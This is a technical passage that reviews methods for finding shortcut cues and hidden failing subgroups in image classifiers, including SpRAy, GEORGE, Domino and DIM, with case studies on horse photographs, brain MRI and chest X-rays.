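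SpRAy computes a map for each picture and shrinks all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the rest of the analysis. Then it compares the maps in pairs. One common measure of similarity, which Delzer and Bender give in their account of the method, is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two maps and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering, which RDX also uses, divides the maps into groups by cutting weak links.

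To estimate the number of groups, the program calculates the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities between maps and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. Each well-separated group produces one small eigenvalue, and the next eigenvalue after these is much larger. Suppose there are four maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. If we leave out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The jump after 0.33 indicates two groups. A person then looks at the pictures and maps in each group to work out what they have in common.

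### Horses and aeroplanes

The best-known result concerns horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network and a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well.

SpRAy found four groups of relevance maps for the Fisher vector classifier. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. In another, it lay on wooden hurdles and other things common in pictures of riding. In the remaining two, it lay on a small source tag at the edge of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

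To test this, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the score for "horse" fell considerably. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Cutting out the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. Both classifiers learned to recognise horses from PASCAL VOC, but only one relied on the tag. So a classifier trained on skewed data doesn't necessarily rely on the skew, and noticing the tags in the collection wouldn't have shown which classifier did.

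The horse example is weaker evidence that clustering discovers unknown shortcuts, because the researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps before SpRAy recovered it. Their aeroplane example is stronger. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. SpRAy revealed a group of aeroplane pictures whose relevance lay on this border, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

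### Rare combinations and gradual cues

Many methods of correcting a biased classifier need labels showing which training pictures contain the misleading cue, but people rarely have such labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by using SpRAy to cluster relevance maps.

In an easy case, they coloured half of the handwritten 0s red and left all other digits white. The relevance maps for the 0s formed two distinct clusters, one for the red 0s and one for the white ones. Their main experiments used few pictures, the cue matched the class label in nearly all of them, and some cues were more complex than a colour. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups.

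Imbalance is a problem for any kind of clustering. In a set of 500 photographs of smiling people, for example, 490 might have a bold watermark and 10 a faint one. Clustering would separate those ten only if their maps were similar enough to form a group, despite differences in faces, poses and lighting. This is even harder if the watermark's strength varies continuously, because there may be no gap between "bold" and "faint".

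Clustering mistakes can do a lot of damage when the model is corrected. Deep feature reweighting, one of the correction methods in the comparison, retrains only the last layer of a network on a set with equally many pictures from every group. Each group is a combination of label and cue, such as "smiling, faint watermark". If the smallest of four groups has ten pictures, the set has forty. If clustering put five of those ten in the group by mistake, half of the group's examples will train the layer incorrectly.

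Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared, and it is the only one that doesn't need these labels. It changes a picture slightly until the classifier's answer changes. A person, or in experiments an unbiased classifier, then checks whether the label should change. For example, the method may turn the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without altering the mouth. That picture goes into the training data with its original label, "not smiling".

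A picture like this is also evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark, since it shows that the watermark can change the classifier's answer. Bender helped to develop the method, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in it would be useful. The checking also takes work, which clustering was meant to save.

### Brain scans and a missing skull

Deciding what counts as a shortcut can be hard, as one medical study shows. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They had 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people, and matched the two groups by age and sex.

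Researchers often use software to remove the skull from such scans before training a classifier. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that this creates an artificial edge around the brain, which a network could use instead of the tissue inside. They trained separate networks on scans with and without the skull. They also made black-and-white versions, in which everything brighter than a threshold became white. At the lowest threshold, little more than the brain's outline remained.

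The table gives the average accuracy on new scans from the same database and on scans from the researchers' own hospital studies:

| Training images | Same database | Local scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, grey | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull removed, grey | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, black and white, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull removed, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
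| Skull removed, black and white, high threshold | 81.6% | About 69% |

In the middle column, removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, and then removing the differences between grey and white matter lowered it by at most three or four. The brain's outline and volume are therefore enough to achieve nearly the same accuracy.

This doesn't prove that the network trained on grey images used only the outline, because the black-and-white results come from other networks. Tinauer and colleagues therefore compared the networks' relevance maps. On average, the relevance for the grey images without skulls lay mainly at the edge of the tissue. By several measures, the maps most similar to these came from the low-threshold network, with a correlation of 0.58. But the regions with the top 10% of relevance had an intersection over union of only 0.15, so the two networks probably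 used partly different features.

The local scans are better evidence of a problem. The network trained on grey scans without skulls lost almost nine percentage points on them, while the one trained on whole heads lost nothing. Removing the skull had shifted the measured brain volumes in the local scans relative to the database, which may explain the drop. Even so, the network trained without skulls did no worse on the local scans than the one trained on whole heads.

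It is debatable whether brain volume is a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors use this shrinkage in diagnosis. The experiments can't fully separate how much of the signal comes from lost tissue, which is a real symptom, and how much comes from the software's edge, which is a shortcut.

Tinauer and colleagues also applied SpRAy to the scans and relevance maps, but they put the results in a supplement. Their main argument depends on the retrained networks and the average maps.

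### Cues that form no cluster

Clusters of activations are useful for checking a collection of pictures, because they can reveal a skew even if the network doesn't use it, and they can group pictures from several classes, such as people holding different fish. Clusters of relevance maps are better for checking a classifier, because a cue with no effect on the score should have little relevance. Relevance maps are still only estimates that depend on the rule for dividing up the score, so Lapuschkin and colleagues went on to remove and insert the tag.

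SpRAy compares relevance maps point by point, so it can split one cue into two groups when the cue appears in two places. It split the source tag this way, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. Clusters of spatially pooled activations would be less likely to split like this. Two cues can also produce similar relevance maps when they occupy the same pixels, as the colour and texture of a background do. Delzer and Bender suggest calculating relevance at a deeper layer, where different units may represent the two cues.

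Both methods can miss a cue that every picture contains. In one training set, software had removed the skull from every scan, so there was no group of scans with the skull for comparison. Tinauer and colleagues had to train on different images to make that comparison.

The tench class is nearly as extreme. If every tench photograph showed a person, a cluster of tench with people would look like an ordinary cluster for the class. The warning sign would be that no cluster showed tench under water. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps, since a concept that lacks an expected cluster may be missing from the training data.

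But people can only notice a missing cluster if they expect it, and it may be missing only because there were too few probe images. Clustering all roughly 1,300 training pictures of the class would largely rule out this explanation. If even a tenth of them showed a tench under water, that would be about 130 pictures.

If the cluster is still missing, a researcher can collect pictures of the missing kind and run them through the network. If the network classifies them correctly, the gap in the data did little harm. Errors would show that the network fails on this kind of picture, but the researcher would need edited photographs to find out whether the missing person is the reason.

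## Can clusters find hidden subgroups on which a classifier fails?

A test set with no photographs of tench under water can't show whether a network recognises them. Even a test set that contains some may not show it, because people usually report one accuracy figure for the whole class. Invented figures for 1,000 test photographs of tench show how a failure can disappear into the average:

| Photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
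|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |
| Fish in a person's hands | 950 | 931 | 98.0% |
| Fish under water | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |

The underwater photographs are a hidden subgroup, a distinct kind of image that has no label of its own within the class. If the network misclassified all 50, its accuracy for the class would still be 93.1%.

Calculating the last two rows requires knowing which photographs show a fish under water, but clusters can stand in for the missing labels. A researcher clusters the late-layer activations of all the tench photographs and calculates the accuracy for each cluster. Suppose cluster A has 940 photographs, 919 of them correctly classified (97.8%), and cluster B has 60, with 32 correct (53.3%). Sorting the clusters by error puts B first. If 45 of its photographs show fish under water, the problem is easy to see, although B's accuracy is higher than the accuracy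 on underwater photographs alone because the other 15 show fish in people's hands.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In medicine, a classifier may fail on the subgroup that matters most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

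The team then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, even though a collapsed lung can be fatal when untreated.

To test whether clustering could have revealed this without the radiologist, they ran k-means on the activations just before the output, using only the test images of one class. They tried two to five clusters. For each number, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most, then kept the pair whose centres were farthest apart. They also tried this on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal".

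| Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| MURA, hardware such as implants | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA, degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

For collapsed lungs, a person looking at the two clusters would probably have noticed the drains. But if the two clusters together contained the whole class, the high-error cluster held only about 6% of the images and roughly a quarter of the cases without drains.

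The MURA clusters were much less useful, even though the network's AUROC was 0.98 for images with hardware and only 0.76 for those with degenerative disease. K-means may not be the only cause. Both selected clusters had far less degenerative disease than the class as a whole, so if all the percentages describe the same images, most of the degenerative cases must have been in clusters that the selection rule excluded. The labels also made a cluster's error rate unreliable, because they marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

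### Why training doesn't erase the subgroups

Late layers can separate subgroups within a class, which may seem surprising because training pushes a classifier's outputs for all images of a class to be alike. During training, the activations of these images in the last layer before the output also move closer together, an effect called neural collapse.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested what remains after the collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. By the end of training, the activations formed five tight clusters, one for each pair. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

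A good reason to cluster each class separately is that subgroups within a class can lie much closer together than the classes do. Suppose two classes lie 10 apart, and one of them contains aeroplanes and dogs, which gather around points only 0.1 apart with a spread of 0.02 around each point. Splitting all the pictures into two clusters returns the two classes, while splitting only the mixed class in two separates the aeroplanes from the dogs.

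Yang and colleagues clustered the activations after reducing them to two dimensions with t-SNE, then used the clusters as labels to train a linear classifier. It recognised the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. This is strong evidence that subgroups can survive in the activations, but the test was easy. The halves of each class were the same size and looked nothing alike, and Nguyen and Kornblith had found that such mixtures are much easier to separate than the kinds within a natural category.

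A difference in accuracy between two subgroups also guarantees some separation between their activations. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) points out that the network's answer depends only on its last-layer activations, so if two subgroups had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both. In the tench example, 98% of one subgroup and 40% of the other lie in the region that the network labels "tench", so their distributions must differ considerably. The subgroups needn't form two clusters, though, because the argument guarantees only that the wrongly classified images lie outside the "tench" region, which the researcher already knew.

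### Clustering and retraining with GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues built a method called GEORGE, which uses clusters both to find weak subgroups and to improve the classifier:

1. Train an ordinary network on the class labels.
2. Collect the activations of the training images just before the final layer, and reduce their dimensions with UMAP.
3. Cluster each class separately. The program chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, then looks for smaller clusters inside them and discards those that seem spurious. Plain k-means often missed small clusters, which tended to be the rare subgroups that mattered.
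4. Train a new network to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. The last step instead solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_c\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c$ is a cluster with $n_c$ images, and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Suppose clusters of 940 and 60 images have average losses of 0.10 and 1.50, and a change to the weights would turn these into 0.15 and 0.80. The overall average would rise from 0.184 to 0.189, so ordinary training would reject the change. GEORGE would accept it, because the worst cluster's loss falls by almost half.

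The researchers tested GEORGE on image sets whose subgroups they knew but hid from the program. Waterbirds contains pictures of water birds and land birds, 95% of them on the matching background. Another set had ten kinds of digit in two classes, with most of the 8s removed. In the CelebA task, the network had to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people were men. The second to fourth columns describe the ordinary network:

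| Images | Overall accuracy | Worst subgroup | Worst cluster | Worst subgroup after GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 63.3% | 76.8% | 76.2% |
| Digits | About 98% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 40.3% | 56.7% | 53.7% |

Accuracy on the worst cluster revealed failures much better than overall accuracy did, though it understated two of the three. GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by up to 13 points and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The paper's headline gain of 22 points comes from a variant of the Waterbirds test in which rare combinations were more common in the validation images, which allowed a better choice among versions of the network.

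The clusters were often very mixed. Sohoni and colleagues measured their precision, the share of a cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and their recall, the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains. For blond men, precision was 0.14 and recall 0.88, which implies that the cluster contained more than a third of all blond faces. A person looking through it probably wouldn't have concluded that the classifier was failing on men. Retraining with the true subgroup labels raised the accuracy for blond men to 89.3%, so better clusters could have helped far more.

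On photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE found a subgroup that the network classified less well, but it didn't fix the problem. Almost half of the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch next to them, which made them easy to classify, and the clusters separated these from the rest. In 70% of runs, the clusters also isolated a group of benign lesions, most of which had needed a biopsy. The network's AUROC was 0.957 overall but only 0.875 when these were the only benign images included. Retraining with the clusters didn't noticeably raise the lower score, and neither did retraining with the true subgroup labels. Some subgroups may look too much like the other class for retraining to help.

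Sohoni and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, GEORGE needs no more data than a method that knows the true subgroups, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Each subgroup must form its own Gaussian cloud in some space, the researcher must have access to that space, and GEORGE must estimate the clouds accurately. A real layer may not provide such a space, and the researchers found that the choice of architecture can greatly affect which subgroups can be recovered.

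### A tree of clusters

*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) shows people where a classifier fails and leaves the repair to them. The program builds a tree of test images by agglomerative clustering, cuts it where the silhouette score is highest and limits clusters to between 5 and 100 images. It then shows the clusters on which the network's accuracy is less than two-thirds of its overall accuracy, worst first. With each cluster, it shows heatmaps of the image areas that affected the predictions and, for comparison, the nearest cluster on which the network does well.

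One test used a network trained to recognise smiles on data in which black hair was much more common among the smiling faces. The network was 93% accurate, but the heatmaps for the worst clusters highlighted hair. In a second network, which lists the objects in everyday scenes, one cluster contained screens that led the network to predict a cup, and another contained teddy bears for which it predicted a bed that wasn't there.

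These examples are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many of the clusters had no recognisable cause. Some would pass the accuracy filter by chance. If a network is 92% accurate, a random group of five images has about a 5% chance of containing two or more errors, which is enough to pass. About eleven out of 200 such groups would therefore pass. Random groups of 50 images would almost never pass.

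Low accuracy in a cluster of late activations is not evidence that its images share a visible property. Images that the network classifies with low confidence lie near the boundary between classes, and they may be grouped together for that reason alone. Krishnakumar and colleagues observed that each split in their tree tended to produce one cluster with higher accuracy and one with lower.

### Borrowing another model's features

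Many newer methods don't cluster the classifier's activations at all. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use CLIP to turn each image into a vector. A mixture model then forms groups, called slices, according to how well each image fits group $j$:

$$P(S_j)\;P(z \mid S_j)\;P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z$ is the CLIP vector, $y$ the true label and $\hat y$ the classifier's prediction. If $\gamma$ is 0, the grouping depends only on the CLIP vectors. If $\gamma$ is large, each group tends to contain one kind of error, such as cats classified as dogs. Because CLIP also represents phrases as vectors, the program can search a long list of phrases for the one that best describes each group.

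Eyuboglu and colleagues used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity to create 1,235 tests with known subgroups on which a classifier does poorly. *Domino* found the subgroup in 36% of the tests, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. The researchers warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

They also kept the grouping method fixed and changed only the vectors. On photographs, vectors from CLIP and from BiT, a large network trained only on images, both scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the activations of the classifier under test. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had failed because it relied on a misleading cue. This makes sense, because a classifier has to represent a cue to rely on it, but it may hardly distinguish a rare kind of image from the rest of its class.

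GEORGE's results also varied with the vectors it clustered. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered BiT's vectors for CelebA instead of the classifier's own activations, the precision for blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93, and retraining brought accuracy on the worst subgroup to 87.3%. The classifier's own activations worked better on the other image sets.

An outside model such as CLIP can provide richer groups, but they reflect the distinctions that model makes. Suppose a classifier fails on pictures from one faulty camera that was mostly used at night. CLIP may not pick up the camera's noise and may group the pictures as night scenes. The group's low accuracy is real, because it is measured from the classifier's own predictions, but "night" is the wrong explanation. Collecting more night scenes from other cameras wouldn't help.

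Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, try to connect the two models. Their method, DIM, looks for directions in CLIP's space that vary together with the classifier's behaviour:

$$\max_{w,\,h}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x)(h^\top z)\big]$$

where $x$ is an image's CLIP vector, $z$ contains the classifier's loss, scores and correctness for that image, and $w$ and $h$ are directions of length 1. After finding one pair of directions, the program subtracts what they explain and looks for the next. It assigns each image to the direction on which it scores highest, then calculates the accuracy for each group.

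In one test, a ResNet-18 learned the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, each containing five narrower ones. It recognised 54.6% of aquatic mammals but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. Across all classes, DIM identified 57.5% of the weak subgroups and *Domino* 35.0%. A version of DIM that ignored the classifier's behaviour identified 52.5%, so using that behaviour added little. The test probably counted the two weakest subgroups in each class, in which case picking two of the five at random would find 40% on average. DIM was also given the correct number of subgroups in advance.

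Training on additional outside pictures that resembled the weak subgroups raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 24.8% to 35.6%. Overall accuracy also rose by ten points, so much of this improvement may come from having more training data.

### Monitoring medical classifiers

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted *Domino* for hospitals. They removed the true labels from the grouping step, so the program can also assign new, unlabelled images to groups. They formed 15 groups from validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images, which prevents a group from looking bad just because the program built it around a few chance errors.

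A network that detects enlarged hearts was around 90% accurate on most groups but below 60% on some. Dividing patients by recorded properties such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. CLIP worked about as well here as BiomedCLIP, a version trained on medical images.

Their most striking result is a group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which another network was 5% accurate. This may be less of a discovery than it seems, because the grouping gave a lot of weight to the network's predictions, so the group may consist mainly of lesions that the network called malignant. If it had called all 738 malignant, its accuracy would have been 2.3%. Malignant lesions are rare in this collection, so a group of lesions called malignant will contain many false positives even if the images have nothing else in common. The comparison with groups based on age or sex is uneven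 because those groups don't use the network's predictions.

### Recent comparisons

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several methods on four image sets with known weak subgroups. Besides *Domino*, GEORGE and k-means, they included HiBug2, which checks accuracy for combinations of descriptive tags, and Spotlight, which looks for dense regions with high loss. In each cell, the first number is the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the true subgroup. The second is the share for the whole group. Both use the best-matching group and ordinary classifiers:

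| Images | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.13 |
| Sums of digits | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

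Plain k-means did badly throughout. In *Domino*'s Waterbirds result, about half of the ten most typical images in the group came from the weak subgroup, but only 5% of the whole group did, so previewing only the most typical images can be misleading.

Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on the top ten images. It works only on networks that first predict a list of labelled concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then classify the image from those predictions. CB-SLICE clusters the concept predictions for misclassified images, so its explanations come from the classifier itself. But the list included the cues behind the planted failures, such as the background in Waterbirds. A failure involving an unlisted concept would be much harder to find.

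*Domino* also did fairly well on the 886 public tests used in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025). It usually came second, behind the paper's new method and ahead of Spotlight and PlaneSpot.

### False alarms

These comparisons mostly score a method on its best group and ignore the others. A method that returns twenty groups, only one of them correct, could get a perfect score. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers favour this kind of measure because subgroups can split or merge, so it is hard to count how many a method has missed.

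*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) does count false alarms. Its SpotCheck test uses artificial pictures and networks that are about 99% accurate except on planted subgroups, where they are almost always wrong. PlaneSpot found 88% of these subgroups, and only 2% of the groups it reported were false. *Domino* and Spotlight had more false alarms. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), PlaneSpot uses the classifier's last-layer activations, reduced to two dimensions, together with its confidence. So the classifier's activations can help find hidden subgroups very well, at least when the failures are this extreme. PlaneSpot's last place in the 2025 comparison suggests that it may not do as well on less obvious failures.

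People can also raise false alarms when they describe a group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a description can fit many images in a group where the classifier does poorly, even though the classifier does well on most other images that fit the description. If cluster B of the tench photographs also happened to contain many green backgrounds, someone might report that the network fails on green backgrounds. Comparing the network's accuracy on 100 new tench photographs with green backgrounds and 100 new ones taken under water would show which description is right.
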